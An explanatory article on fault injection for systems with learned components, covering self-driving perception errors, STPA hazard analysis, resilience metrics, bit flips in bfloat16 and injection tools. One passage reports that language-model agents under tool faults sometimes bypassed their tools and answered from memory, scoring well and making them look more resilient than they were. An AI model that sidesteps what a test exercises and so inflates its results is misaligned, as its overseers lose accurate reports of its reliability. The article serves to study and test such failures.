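# Fault injection for systems that contain machine learning: designing experiments that find failures before deployment

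## What fault injection is and what a learned component changes

Fault injection means deliberately putting faults into a system, or into a simulation of it, to see how the system behaves. Engineers began in the 1970s by shorting connections on circuit boards, and later wrote software that overwrites values in memory while a program runs. *Fault injection for dependability validation* (Arlat, Aguera and colleagues, 1990) describes a tool that injected faults at the pins of chips, and its use on a railway interlocking system and a communication system for distributed computers. Fault injection saves time because engineers can produce on demand a fault that might otherwise occur once in several years.

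People run such experiments for two reasons, which Arlat, Costes and colleagues (1993), in *Fault Injection and Dependability Evaluation of Fault-Tolerant Systems*, call fault removal and fault forecasting. Fault removal means finding design mistakes in the mechanisms meant to handle faults, so that engineers can correct them. Fault forecasting means estimating how well those mechanisms will work in service. The purpose affects almost every later choice, because a search for design mistakes can go straight to the hardest cases, while an estimate needs faults and operating conditions in roughly the proportions the system will meet.

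Fault injection is older than machine learning and can be applied to it with some changes. A learned component is a part whose behaviour comes from training on data, such as a neural network that finds vehicles in camera images.

### One frame in a driving program

The software of a self-driving car forms a loop. Sensors (cameras, radar, laser scanners) measure the surroundings. Perception, typically a neural network followed by conventional tracking code, turns the measurements into a list of objects with positions and speeds. Planning chooses a path and a speed, control converts them into steering, throttle and brake commands, and actuators carry out the commands. Many designs add a monitor and a fallback. The monitor checks values or behaviour for signs of trouble. When it raises an alarm, the fallback takes over with a simpler behaviour, such as braking to a stop in the lane.

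Other systems have the same parts under different names. For a learned controller in a data centre, the sensor readings are queue lengths, and the actions are moving jobs between machines. An agent built on a language model takes the text a software tool returns as its sensor reading, and its action is the next tool call. Faults can enter at any part or on the links between parts. *LLMs-Powered Real-Time Fault Injection* (2025), a study of vehicle systems, lists sensor and actuator faults, software bugs and communication faults.

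Suppose a car follows another at 20 metres per second with a steady gap of 40 metres, and its perception system updates the distance ten times a second. The injector overwrites the distance with 120 metres for a single frame. These figures are invented, but *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) describes a tool that injects faults of this form. It corrupts an output variable of a driving module for a set number of consecutive scenes, starting at a randomly chosen scene.

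If the planner uses each distance as it arrives, a wrong distance has little effect. The planner commands a gentle acceleration of, say, 2 metres per second squared, then cancels it a tenth of a second later when the correct distance arrives. By then the car has gained 0.2 metres per second.

If tracking code sits in between, it smooths the readings by adding 70 per cent of the previous estimate to 30 per cent of the new one. The corrupted frame then moves the estimate to 0.7 × 40 + 0.3 × 120 = 64 metres, so the error is 24 metres instead of 80. But each correct reading afterwards removes only 30 per cent of the remaining error, which is roughly 24, 16.8, 11.8, 8.2, 5.8, 4.0 and 2.8 metres in successive frames before it drops below 2. If the planner accelerates whenever the estimated gap exceeds 42 metres, the car accelerates for seven frames and gains 1.4 metres per second, seven times as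 much as without smoothing, even though the largest error is smaller.

On a quiet road even this does no harm, because the planner brakes a little and the gap recovers. But if the gap is shorter and the car ahead brakes hard during those seven frames, the following car speeds up when it should slow down, and it may not have enough room to stop.

### From fault to hazard

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines the standard terms for such a sequence. A *fault* is the cause of an error. An *error* is the resulting incorrect part of the system's state, which may lead to a failure. A *failure* is an event in which the system's behaviour departs from correct behaviour. Safety engineering adds the *hazard*, a state that can lead to an accident. For example, driving too close to the car ahead is a hazard.

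By these definitions, the injector in the example wrote an error, not a fault. The wrong distance stands in for whatever might have produced it, such as a flipped bit, a bug or a stray radar reflection. Arlat's *Dependable Computing and Assessment of Dependability* describes this as a general trend, in which experimenters emulate the consequences of faults in software because physical injection is difficult. The run shows how a wrong distance affects the car, but not whether any real fault would produce that wrong distance.

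The chain also repeats from level to level. Laprie calls its steps activation (a fault produces an error), propagation (the error reaches the output as a failure) and causation (the failure becomes a fault in whatever depends on that output). When perception reports 120 metres, its failure is a fault in the car, which has not failed yet. A statement that "the system failed" therefore means little until the tester has defined the system's boundary.

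Most faults never get to the end of the chain. Some stay dormant. A flipped bit in a memory cell that no program reads, for example, produces no error. An error can also disappear before it reaches the output, which is called masking. Avizienis and colleagues trace masking to two properties of a system. One is redundancy, which may be deliberate, as when three computers vote on a result, or accidental. The other is ordinary behaviour, because the program may never need the wrong value or may overwrite it first, as the next frame did in the version of the example without smoothing. Even an unmasked error that causes a failure does not always create a hazard. A car that accelerates for no reason on an empty road has failed, but it has endangered no one because the road was empty.

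Arlat writes the chain as a product of probabilities:

Dependability ≈ 1 − Pr(fault) × Pr(error | fault) × Pr(failure | error)

He uses it to argue that redundancy raises the first probability, because extra components bring extra faults. Start-up tests and background checks tend to raise the second, because they activate faults that would otherwise have stayed dormant. A fault-tolerant design is therefore better than a plain one only if it reduces the third by far more than it adds to the other two. Fault injection is better suited to measuring the third than the other two.

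### The four parts of an experiment

Arlat and colleagues described any series of injection experiments by four sets, with the initials FARM, and defined them as follows in the 1993 paper.

- *F*, the faults. In the example: the distance variable, the value 120 metres, one frame.
- *A*, the activations, meaning the data and activity that exercise the system while the fault is present. Here it is the traffic scenario: two cars, their speeds, the gap, whatever the car ahead does next.
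- *R*, the readouts, or what the experimenters record: estimated and true gaps, commands, alarms, and the time of each.
- *M*, the measures, which they compute afterwards from the other three, such as the share of errors that the monitor detects.

People tend to underspecify *A*. The same wrong distance was harmless on a quiet road and dangerous behind a braking car, so a report that lists its faults but includes little detail about its scenarios omits half of the input.

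The readouts should show whether the fault in each run became an error, whether any mechanism detected it, and whether the system tolerated it. Arlat and colleagues draw these steps as a graph, and two of its paths need care. If the fault never became an error, the run provides no information about how the system handles errors, and they count it as non-significant for that purpose. If the system appears to have tolerated an error that nothing detected, some unobserved mechanism may have removed it, or the error may still be there and the recording stopped too soon. Many runs are likely to follow this second path when a component recomputes its output every frame.

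Failure rates from fault injection need a stated denominator. Suppose that, of 1,000 injected faults, 400 produce an error and 20 of those end in a failure. The failure rate is 2 per cent of injected faults, or 5 per cent of errors. Neither figure is a rate per hour of driving. Arlat and colleagues stress that such results are conditional probabilities, which someone must combine with the rate at which faults occur. If one such fault arises every 10,000 hours, 2 per cent gives one failure in 500,000 hours. The hourly failure rate cannot be calculated this way if the fault rate is unknown.

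The scheme needs little change for learned components. *Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning* (2021) adapts it to an image classifier paired with a safety monitor. One module generates the test data, another runs the classifier and monitor and collects the readouts, and a third computes metrics for the different components.

### What changes when part of the system is learned

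In a conventional program, a developer writes the decision logic, and a tester can check each branch against a requirement. Yu, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Failure Analysis and Fault Injection in AI Systems*, contrast this with neural networks, whose logic is learned from large datasets. No document specifies the distance a network should output for every possible image, or the value each weight should have. Testers instead compare the injected run with a golden run, which is the same scenario without the fault, and set requirements on the whole system, such as a minimum gap. Matching the golden run doesn't prove that the output is correct. If the network misses a cyclist even without the fault, both runs may agree and be wrong.

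In that case nothing has broken, which raises the question of where the fault is. Yu and colleagues describe data drift, in which the inputs come to differ from the training data, and concept drift, in which the relation between inputs and right answers changes. Either can make an undamaged network fail. In the vocabulary above, data drift can count as a development fault that lay dormant until some input activated it. An injection campaign will find that fault only if the set *A* happens to contain an input that activates it.

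Learned components also tend to fail without any obvious sign of error. A conventional program with a corrupted memory address often crashes, and a watchdog timer can detect that it has stopped responding and restart it. A network with a corrupted weight will usually go on returning a distance in metres, in the right format and on time, so checks for crashes, delays and malformed messages will not detect the fault. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) describes a case in which a maintenance assistant retrieves a superseded procedure, its language model presents the procedure as current, and a technician follows it. The technician's action is wrong even though no component appears to have failed in isolation.

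A perception network runs many times a second, so a transient fault may affect one output and be gone by the next, while a permanent fault in a stored weight is present in every frame, including any in which it matters. Each action also changes what the sensors measure next, so an error in one output can affect later inputs. A language-model agent starts fresh less often, because its later steps depend on what it has written to memory or already done in the outside world. Pan and colleagues list stale memory and unbounded retries among the ways an agent's loop can fail even though each output looks plausible.

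The conventional code around the network also affects what a fault does. A plausibility check that rejects any jump of more than 10 metres between frames would have removed the false value of 120 metres, whereas the smoothing filter spread it over seven frames. Testing the network alone would have shown neither effect, so a fault-injection study of a bare network is rather weak evidence about the product that contains it. Faults in other components can also affect the network. *Grand Challenges in Resilience* (Bagchi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2019) remarked that there was a vast literature on deliberate attacks against machine learning but little on models that withstand unexpected inputs caused by other system components misbehaving. The monitor belongs in the test as well, because it can miss a real problem or raise a false alarm, and a false alarm that stops a car on a motorway is itself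 a hazard.

### Resilience, robustness and reliability

People often use "reliability", "robustness" and "resilience" interchangeably, but a claim about one is not evidence for the others. Avizienis and colleagues define reliability as continuity of correct service. A car can be reliable because faults are rare, yet be unable to handle one when it occurs. Robustness is the ability to keep working in conditions outside the normal range, as when a lane-keeping system still works with a dirty lens. Resilience is the ability to keep behaving acceptably under faults and to recover from them. For example, when a resilient car's camera fails, a monitor detects the failure and the car pulls over using radar.

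Bagchi and colleagues divide resilience into what designers build in beforehand and what works at run time, letting a system "bounce back" after a failure. Fault injection can test both, but only if the run continues long enough after the fault to show recovery, rather than ending at the first wrong output.

### How it differs from other tests

The table applies six methods to driving or to the services behind it. The examples are constructed.

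| Method | What the tester varies | Example of what it finds | Example of what it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault injection | Values, timing or parts inside the running system | One wrong distance makes the car accelerate for seven frames | A rare vehicle type that the healthy network never detects, if no scenario contains it |
| Accuracy testing | Nothing; the tester scores answers on labelled examples | The network overlooks one cyclist in fifty | What the car does after overlooking one |
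| Distribution-shift testing | The kind of input, such as weather or country | Detection gets worse in snow | A frozen camera that keeps sending its last, perfectly ordinary image |
| Adversarial-example testing | The input, by a small change computed to mislead | A sticker that makes the network misread a stop sign | A radar message that arrives half a second late |
| Formal verification | Nothing; a proof covers every case in a mathematical model | A permitted input for which the controller accelerates towards an obstacle | A memory fault that the model leaves out |
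| Chaos engineering (fault experiments on production services) | Servers, network links or load | Cars retry a dead map service until they overload its backup | A map service that promptly returns wrong speed limits, if the team watches only delays and error messages |

Accuracy testing is the method people most often mistake for evidence of reliability. Pan and colleagues argue that average accuracy on a benchmark measures capability, whereas reliability concerns whether a system performs its intended function over a stated period and under stated conditions. A system may be more or less reliable than its network's accuracy suggests, because the surrounding code may compensate for a mediocre network or undermine an excellent one.

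The borders between the methods are not sharp. *Validation Frameworks for Self-Driving Vehicles* (2020) counts a pattern that an attacker has placed on a traffic sign among the faults of a self-driving car, next to a dead camera, and Avizienis and colleagues also include malicious faults in their classification. What sets adversarial testing apart is the way it chooses the disturbance. The fast gradient sign attack, which Bagchi and colleagues set out, computes

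x̃ = x + η · sign(∇ₓJ(w, x, y))

where x is the original input, y the right answer, w the network's weights, J the cost that training tries to make small, and η the size of the change. The attack moves every pixel a little in the direction that increases the cost. A cosmic ray or a loose cable has no such aim. The success rate of an attack is therefore a poor guide to how often random faults cause failures, and a network that shrugs off random noise may still fall to a computed pattern.

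Formal verification gives the strongest guarantee in the table, but that guarantee depends on every assumption in its model. Arlat notes that the method has real difficulty with complex systems. Engineers on Delta-4, a European project to build a fault-tolerant distributed architecture, formally verified a communication protocol. Fault injection then exposed two deficiencies in the protocol's fault tolerance.

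## Deciding what counts as a failure and how to measure it

Since a learned component has no detailed specification, testers have to decide which outcomes count as failures. They should do so before the first run, because afterwards it is tempting to choose thresholds the system happens to meet.

One way to decide what counts as a failure is to start from accidents and work backwards. Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) does this in four steps, which the *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) explains in detail. The analysts state what must not happen, draw the system as control loops, look for commands that could lead to a hazard, and look for the causes of those commands. STPA treats safety as a control problem, so it also covers accidents in which every part works as designed.

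### STPA on an automatic brake

A hypothetical function brakes a car in town when the car is about to hit something. A camera network and a radar measure the distance to the nearest obstacle. A controller calculates the car's stopping distance at a deceleration of 6 metres per second squared, and commands full braking when the distance to the obstacle is within 5 metres of that stopping distance. The driver can override the braking with the accelerator.

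The analysis begins with losses, meaning outcomes that the people concerned are not willing to accept. Here they are death or injury (L1) and damage to property (L2). Next come the hazards, each with the losses it can lead to:

- H1: the car can no longer stop before the obstacle ahead (L1, L2).
- H2: the car brakes hard on a clear road, so a following car may hit it (L1, L2).
- H3: the car stands in a traffic lane after the obstacle has gone (L1, L2).

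A camera failure is one possible cause of H1, so it does not belong on this list. Analysts who name components this early tend to overlook other causes. The *STPA Handbook* also advises against using the word "unsafe" in a hazard, because it does not specify the condition to be measured. Inverting each hazard gives a requirement. For H1, the requirement is that the car must always be able to stop before the obstacle ahead.

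In the second step the analysts draw the control structure. The controller sends commands to the brakes, and the camera, radar and wheel-speed sensors send feedback to the controller. The driver is above the controller in the structure and can override it. The controller also holds a process model, which is its current estimate of the distance, the closing speed and whether anything is there. The diagram shows which parts of the system can command which others, but does not assume that the commands are carried out.

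An unsafe control action is a command that leads to a hazard in a particular context. There are four ways for this to happen, and each applies to the brake:

- The controller does not brake when the distance left has shrunk to the stopping distance (H1).
- It brakes fully on a clear road (H2), or too weakly when a child is standing in the road (H1).
- It brakes half a second late (H1). At 15 metres per second the car covers 7.5 metres in that time, which is more than the 5-metre margin.
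- It releases the brakes before the car has stopped (H1), or holds them after the obstacle has gone (H3).

The context matters because full braking is dangerous on a clear road and necessary in front of a child. Rubaiyat, Qin and Alemzadeh (2018), in *Experimental Resilience Assessment of An Open-Source Driving Agent*, systematically listed the contexts for openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system. They used two variables, the headway time and whether the car was closing on the one ahead. Headway time is the distance to the car ahead divided by the car's own speed, and they took 2 to 3 seconds as safe. Two ranges for each variable give four contexts, and in each the system can give or withhold either of two commands, accelerate and decelerate. They marked six of these sixteen cases as hazardous. For example, accelerating is hazardous whenever the car is closing, while braking is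 hazardous only when the headway is long and the car is not closing.

The last step is to ask why the controller would issue such a command, or fail to issue one. The network may miss the obstacle, a distance message may arrive late, or the assumed braking of 6 metres per second squared may be wrong on ice. The brakes may also fail to carry out a correct command. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) describes a spacecraft whose legs vibrated as they unfolded. The vibration produced a touchdown signal, so the computer's process model changed to "on the ground" and the computer switched off the thrusters in mid-air. A presentation published by the International Council on Systems Engineering (INCOSE) describes a craft whose software shut down the descent engines 40 metres above the surface. The presentation uses the phrase "unsafe but not unreliable" for dangers that arise without any part failing.

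Each cause suggests a fault to inject. *Systems-theoretic Safety Assessment of Robotic Telesurgical Systems* (Alemzadeh, Chen and colleagues, 2015) uses the causes it identifies to choose where in the software to inject a fault, which variable to change and what condition triggers the change. For the brake, one such fault would be a distance message that arrives half a second late while a stationary car is 25 metres ahead.

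Finding causes is the least mechanical part of STPA. Thomas (2025) proposes a formal structure for it in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, partly because new practitioners get stuck there and partly to help reviewers find gaps. STPA is a worst-case analysis that shows testers what to look for, but it gives no probabilities, so they still have to measure how often it happens.

The hazards then need thresholds that a program can check in every frame of a run. For the invented brake they might be:

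| Hazard | What to record | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| H1: cannot stop in time | Distance free of obstacles minus stopping distance at 6 m/s² | 0 m or less in any frame |
| H2: hard braking on a clear road | Deceleration while the next 50 m are clear | Over 3 m/s² for more than 0.5 s |
| H3: standing in a live lane | Time at a standstill with a clear road ahead | More than 5 s |

Testers should take these quantities from the simulator's record of where everything is, because the injected fault may have corrupted the car's estimates.

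Published thresholds are similar in form. DriveFI, the tool in *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles*, counts a hazard when the car comes within 1.0 metre of the nearest obstacle in its path or strays more than 0.80 metres from the centre of its lane. At about that distance from the centre, a car 1.9 metres wide reaches the edge of a lane 3.5 metres wide. None of DriveFI's 50 golden runs per scenario crossed either threshold. This is worth checking first, because if fault-free runs already count as hazardous, it is hard to tell which hazards the faults caused.

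### How much margin one bad frame uses up

The quantity recorded for H1 has a name, the safety potential. *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles* defines it as

δ = d_safe − d_stop

where d_safe is the distance the car can travel without hitting anything and d_stop is the distance it needs to stop. The car is safe while δ is above zero, both along the road and sideways. A critical fault is one that takes δ from above zero to zero or below.

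For a car braking in a straight line, the stopping distance follows from its speed v and its deceleration a. Stopping takes v/a seconds at an average speed of v/2, so

d_stop = v² / 2a

A car braking in a straight line from 33.5 metres per second (about 120 km/h), at an assumed constant deceleration of 6 metres per second squared, stops in 33.5² / (2 × 6), or about 93.5 metres. DriveFI solves the equations of motion numerically instead of using this formula, because the car may be turning as it brakes.

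Now suppose a fault makes the car accelerate at 2 metres per second squared for one frame. DriveFI works at 7.5 frames per second, so a frame lasts 0.133 seconds and the car gains 0.27 metres per second. Its stopping distance rises to 33.77² / 12, or about 95.0 metres, which reduces the margin by about 1.5 metres.

The loss is roughly v × Δv / a, where Δv is the unwanted gain in speed, so it is smaller when the car is moving slowly. At 10 metres per second, the same fault loses 0.45 metres. The loss is larger if the car should have been braking, because the faulty frame also delays the braking. At 33.5 metres per second, the total is then about 6 metres. The loss grows more than in proportion to the length of the fault, because the car gets closer to the obstacle as well as faster. Thirty frames of the same acceleration, or 4 seconds, use up about 66 metres.

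One bad frame therefore matters only when the margin is already small. In an example from the DriveFI paper, another car changes lanes and cuts δ from 20 metres to 2, and a corrupted throttle command then makes it negative. With the figures above, one bad frame would reduce the 2-metre margin to half a metre, and a second would use up the rest.

The value of δ also depends on how the tester computes d_safe. The paper's definition covers moving objects, but its calculation uses the distance to the closest object. Suppose another car is 40 metres ahead, also travelling at 33.5 metres per second. Using that distance as d_safe gives δ = 40 − 93.5 = −53.5 metres, which would classify ordinary motorway driving as a hazard. If the tester instead adds the distance the car ahead would need to stop, and that is also 93.5 metres, d_safe is 133.5 metres and δ is 40 metres. Testers who report the safety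 potential should state which calculation they used.

### Metrics for components, systems and recovery

The safety potential describes one moment in one run. To summarise a campaign, testers use metrics at three levels.

| Level | Metric | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Component | Silent data corruption (SDC) rate | Runs with a wrong output and no alarm ÷ faults injected |
| Component | Detected unrecoverable error (DUE) rate | Runs that end in a crash or hang ÷ faults injected |
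| Component | Accuracy loss | Accuracy without faults − accuracy with faults |
| Component | Architectural vulnerability factor (AVF) | Bit flips in a hardware structure that affect the output ÷ all bit flips in it |
| System | Mission success rate | Missions completed in the allowed time ÷ missions started |
| System | Violations per km | Traffic violations ÷ kilometres driven |
| System | Hazard rate | Runs with a hazard ÷ runs in which the fault took effect |
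| System | Time to hazard | Time of hazard − time of fault |
| Recovery | Detection coverage | Errors that raise an alarm ÷ all errors |
| Recovery | Time to recover | Time of return to acceptable behaviour − time of fault |
| Recovery | Share of performance retained | Score with faults ÷ score without faults |

Component metrics suit questions about hardware. For example, multiplying the architectural vulnerability factor (AVF) of a chip's registers by the rate at which their bits flip gives the rate at which flips affect the output. *Analyzing and Improving Resilience and Robustness of Autonomous Systems* (Wan, Swaminathan and colleagues) accepts such rates for judging a single processor but argues that they don't capture how a fault spreads through the rest of the system.

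An SDC rate also depends on where the tester looks for the wrong output. In the DriveFI experiments, testers flipped bits in the results of graphics-processor instructions and counted an SDC only when the final steering, throttle or brake command changed. By that definition, the SDC rate was 1.9 per cent. The DUE rate was 7.35 per cent, of which 61 per cent were crashes and the rest hangs. The paper says backup systems should handle these crashes and hangs, but it reports no test of such a system.

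At the system level, *AVFI* (Jha, Banerjee and colleagues, 2019) defines mission success rate, violations per kilometre, accidents per kilometre and the time from a fault to the first violation. Each can mislead when reported alone. A car that freezes at the start commits no violations, and a car that runs red lights may complete its mission on time. Violations per kilometre counts touching the kerb the same as hitting a pedestrian, so accidents need a separate count. The time to first violation exists only for runs that had one, so a report should give its average alongside the share of runs that had none.

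Success rates can also hide a large loss of performance. Wan and colleagues added random noise to the depth camera of a simulated drone. When the noise had a standard deviation of 1 metre, the drone still completed 95 per cent of its flights, but they took 25 per cent longer. At 2 metres it completed 82 per cent, and the average flight took more than twice as long.

A hazard rate, like any other failure rate, depends on which runs are counted in the denominator. Rubaiyat and colleagues compared faults injected in the contexts from their STPA with faults injected at random times, using 5,640 runs for each. They report hazard rates of 35.8 per cent for the STPA contexts and 29.0 per cent for random timing. But the STPA figure excludes about a third of the runs, in which the context never arose and so the fault never took effect. As a share of all runs, it falls to 23.3 per cent, below the rate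 for random timing. The random faults also lasted until the end of the run, while the others stopped when the context ended. The comparison is therefore weak evidence for either method.

A system must detect a hazard before it can recover from it. In the runs that used STPA contexts, openpilot raised an alert in 69.5 per cent of the hazardous cases. It also raised 656 alerts in runs without a hazard, 42 per cent of all its alerts. A system that raised an alert in every run would have perfect coverage, so reports of coverage should always include the share of needless alerts.

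An alert helps only if the driver has time to act on it. Rubaiyat and colleagues found that the average gap between alert and hazard was between 2.7 and 6.1 seconds, depending on the scenario. Because the average driver reaction time is about 1.8 seconds, they conclude that drivers generally have enough time. This conclusion applies only to runs with an alert, and the shortest gaps can't be determined from an average.

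To measure recovery time, testers must first define "recovered". The DriveFI testers added up how much more the car braked than in the golden run. After 30 frames of corrupted throttle, this sum rose as the car shed its extra speed, then levelled off when its braking matched the golden run again. Testers can treat that moment as the end of the recovery, provided that the gap to other vehicles is also back to normal. The car's position is a poor guide because a car that sped up for a few seconds stays permanently ahead of its position in the golden run.

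For systems without a physical hazard, the share of performance they retain under faults is often a more useful measure. In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) injected faults into the link between language-model agents and the software tools they call. The agents still completed 88 to 97 per cent of their tasks, depending on the model and the agent software, but their average task-completion score, which another language model awarded, fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10, a retention of 40 per cent.

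Runs that time out or crash have no score, so testers have to decide how to count them. Iannillo and colleagues gave them zero, which produced the 60 per cent fall. Leaving them out would have made it 57 per cent. The difference would be much larger for an agent that crashes often. Iannillo and colleagues also found runs that scored well because the agent had bypassed its tools. In one, the agent did every unit conversion from memory and got 9.8 out of 10 for fulfilling the task. A fault in a tool cannot affect an agent that never calls it, so such runs make agents look more resilient than they are.

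### The module vulnerability factor

Testers often want to know which part of a system most needs protection. *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles* ranks parts by a module vulnerability factor. The testers corrupt one output, such as the steering angle, in many runs. For each run they record the car's smallest distance to an obstacle in its path and its largest distance from the lane centre. The factor is the share of runs in which the car came closer to an obstacle, or strayed further from the lane centre, than in any golden (fault-free) run.

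The values for Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, were 46 per cent for steering angle, 43 per cent for lane classification, 10 per cent for obstacle classification and 7 per cent for throttle.

The lowest of these is hard to tell from chance. If we add one run with a harmless fault to the 50 golden runs, each of the 51 runs is equally likely to have the smallest distance to an obstacle, so the harmless run has it about 2 per cent of the time. The same holds for the largest distance from the lane centre, so a fault with no effect would score up to about 4 per cent on average. Some sets of golden runs cover a narrower range than others, and if the two distances vary independently, about one set in eight would give a harmless fault 7 per cent or more. The values for steering and lane classification are far above this, but a claim about the throttle would need more golden runs and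 a confidence interval.

Even a run with a high value, well outside the golden range, can be safe. In Apollo's golden runs, the median largest distance from the lane centre was 0.31 metres, while the hazard threshold was 0.80 metres. In one campaign, random faults lasting 10 to 100 frames raised the largest distance from 0.34 to 0.7 metres without causing any hazards.

The factor also depends on the rest of the system. In DriveAV, Nvidia's driving software, lane classification did not rank among the vulnerable outputs. The paper attributes this partly to a separate network, absent from Apollo, that detects free road. A module's vulnerability factor in one car is therefore a poor guide to its factor in another.

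### When a component metric misleads

A network can have a high SDC rate without causing hazards in the vehicle. The DriveFI paper cites earlier studies of bare perception networks with SDC rates as high as 20 per cent. In its own 2,400 runs with bit flips in DriveAV, 1.9 per cent of the faults changed a command to the car and none caused a hazard. New sensor data, redundant sensors and smoothing removed the errors or limited their effect.

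In openpilot, corrupting two outputs of the same vision module had very different effects. Rubaiyat and colleagues corrupted the module's estimate of the distance to the car ahead in 557 runs and saw no hazards, because openpilot relied mainly on radar for that distance. When they corrupted its lane positions, 539 of 540 runs led to a hazard. A single silent data corruption (SDC) rate for the vision module would have averaged the two together and hidden this difference.

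A low rate can mislead in the opposite direction. In Apollo, random corruption of a single output for a single frame never caused a hazard. DriveFI used a statistical model of the car to pick the faults most likely to be critical. These made up 0.20 per cent of the combinations of fault and frame in one scenario and 0.36 per cent in another, and there were none in a third. When injected, 82 per cent of the selected faults caused a hazard, and 95 per cent of those hazards were accidents involving a pedestrian. Many of the critical frames came just as the pedestrian first entered the car's model of the world, or as the car began to brake. An error rate averaged over all frames would be close to zero for such a car, so a report should also give the worst outcome and the scene in which it occurred.

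## Choosing which faults to inject and where

A hazard analysis gives testers a list of causes to reproduce, such as a distance message that arrives half a second late. To inject one, they need a fault model, which specifies the kind of fault, where it occurs, what value it takes, when it starts and how long it lasts. The location is often the hardest to choose because testers can imitate the same error at several points. For example, a wrong distance estimate can start in a defective circuit on the chip, a corrupted network weight, a bug in the tracking code or a dirty lens, and a tester can inject the fault at any of them.

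### Injection points from the chip to outside services

| Injection point | Real faults it stands for | How testers inject it | Cost | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical hardware | Particle strikes, manufacturing defects, wear | Particle beam, or simulation of the chip's logic gates | Very high | Beam: where the fault struck. Simulation: what a whole car does |
| Processor state | A wrong bit in a register or an instruction's result | A tool that alters the running program | Moderate per run, but most runs end in masking | Faults in circuits that no instruction exposes |
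| Weights and activations (the values passed between layers) | Corrupted memory, arithmetic errors inside a layer | Extra code in the machine-learning framework | Low | Most crashes and hangs; whether the chip could produce the error |
| Module outputs | Anything upstream that ends in, say, a wrong distance | Overwriting a variable | Low, apart from the driving simulator | Whether the module would ever produce that value |
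| Sensor data | Dirt, noise, a dead or frozen camera | Editing images or readings before perception | Low, though realistic images take work | Faults inside the computer |
| Messages and timing | Congestion, lost packets, an overloaded processor | A proxy that delays, drops or reorders messages | Low, but exact repetition is difficult | Wrong values that arrive on time |
| Tools and services | Outages, error replies, changed interfaces | A proxy or a stand-in service | Low | Faults inside the system that calls them |

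In a beam test, engineers put a working chip in a stream of particles and count its errors. Yu and colleagues describe neutron tests of Google's TPUs, chips built for neural networks, with data equivalent to more than 30 million years of natural exposure. In a related test, most of the neutron-induced faults did not change what the networks detected or how they classified it. A beam produces real faults, including some in circuits that a simulator may leave out. But the tester can't choose exactly where or when a particle strikes, and the beam does not reproduce manufacturing defects.

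Gate-level simulation lets the tester choose exactly where to inject a fault, but it is slow. In *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026) spent over three million simulator hours on a reduced model of a data-centre graphics processor (GPU) running 63 small test programs. About 53,000 runs ended in a wrong output, a detected error or a hang, so finding each one took more than 56 simulator hours on average. A driving system would be far too large for this method.

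Testers should find out how a chip protects its memory before they flip bits in it. Many chips use error-correcting codes (ECC), which store extra bits with each word so that the hardware can repair a single flipped bit. DriveFI assumed that such codes protected memory and caches, so it injected its low-level faults elsewhere in the GPU's state. Hardware with ECC would normally repair a single flipped bit in a stored weight, so injecting that fault is more realistic on a chip without ECC.

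A timing fault can occur even when every value is correct. If a distance reading arrives half a second late, a check on the size of the number will not reject it, because it was correct when the sensor measured it, but a check on its timestamp will.

Tools already exist for injecting faults into the upper layers. Yu and colleagues list Toxiproxy and ChaosBlade for slow and unreliable networks, Istio for error responses from services, and MOA and scikit-multiflow for gradual changes in the input data. Agents built on language models need additional fault types for their tool calls.

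### One flipped bit in a 16-bit number

Many networks store their numbers in a 16-bit format called bfloat16. It has one sign bit *s*, eight exponent bits that form a whole number *e*, and seven fraction bits that form a whole number *f*. Apart from a few special cases, the value is

(−1)^s × 2^(e − 127) × (1 + f/128)

For 0.5, *s* is 0, *e* is 126 and *f* is 0. Flipping a single bit then has these effects:

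| Flipped bit | New value |
|---|---|
| Lowest fraction bit | 0.5039 |
| Highest fraction bit | 0.75 |
| Lowest exponent bit | 1 |
| Second-highest exponent bit | 2.7 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| Highest exponent bit | 1.7 × 10³⁸ |
| Sign bit | −0.5 |

The lowest fraction bit adds 1/128 of the value. The highest exponent bit adds 128 to *e*, which multiplies the value by 2¹²⁸.

Suppose this number is a weight in a neuron, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the products. If the input is 1 and the normal total is about 10, the first flip changes the total by 0.004, which almost certainly won't change the network's answer. Flipping the highest exponent bit makes the total 1.7 × 10³⁸, so the other inputs no longer matter. If the next layer then doubles that total, the result is too large for the format and becomes infinity. Subtracting infinity from infinity gives NaN ("not a number"), which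 spreads to almost every later calculation that uses it.

A range check is a defence that needs little computation. If the totals in this layer never exceed 50 in normal use, the program can reject anything above 100. The check catches only one of the 16 possible flips in this weight, but that flip does by far the most damage. It misses the other 15 because they leave the weight between −0.5 and 1.

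The result also depends on the original value and the number format. Every value with a magnitude below 2 has a 0 in the highest exponent bit, so flipping that bit makes the value enormous or turns it into infinity or NaN. Larger values have a 1 there, and the flip shrinks them almost to zero. Most network weights are well below 2, so the first, more dangerous effect is more common. FP16, another 16-bit format, has only five exponent bits, and the same flip turns 0.5 into 32,768.

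Range checks have limits. *Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption with Different Training Characteristics* examined bounds on gradients, the values used to adjust each weight during training. It reports that a suitable bound reduced the performance loss from silent corruption, but the bound did not prevent NaNs and could make training worse on healthy hardware.

### Tools for injecting faults

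Instruction-level injectors change the results of individual GPU instructions. Yu and colleagues describe three of them. SASSIFI adds its injection code at compile time, NVBitFI loads it at run time, and GPU-Qin uses a debugger. These tools can test any part of a GPU program, including code outside the neural network. However, instructions aren't labeled by layer, so explaining a result in terms of the network takes extra work.

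Framework-level injectors work on the network's own operations. *TensorFI* (Chen, Narayanan and colleagues, 2020) describes a tool that copies the graph of operations in a TensorFlow program and replaces each operation with a version that can corrupt its output. The user changes one line of code and specifies in a settings file which operations to corrupt and how. The tool can set an output to zero, replace one or all of its values with random ones, or flip a bit in one or all of them.

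Chen and colleagues assume that a fault is transient and affects only the output of the operation in which it occurs. They also assume that the model's weights are correct. Their tool therefore does not cover damaged weights or a fault in one operation that overwrites another's data.

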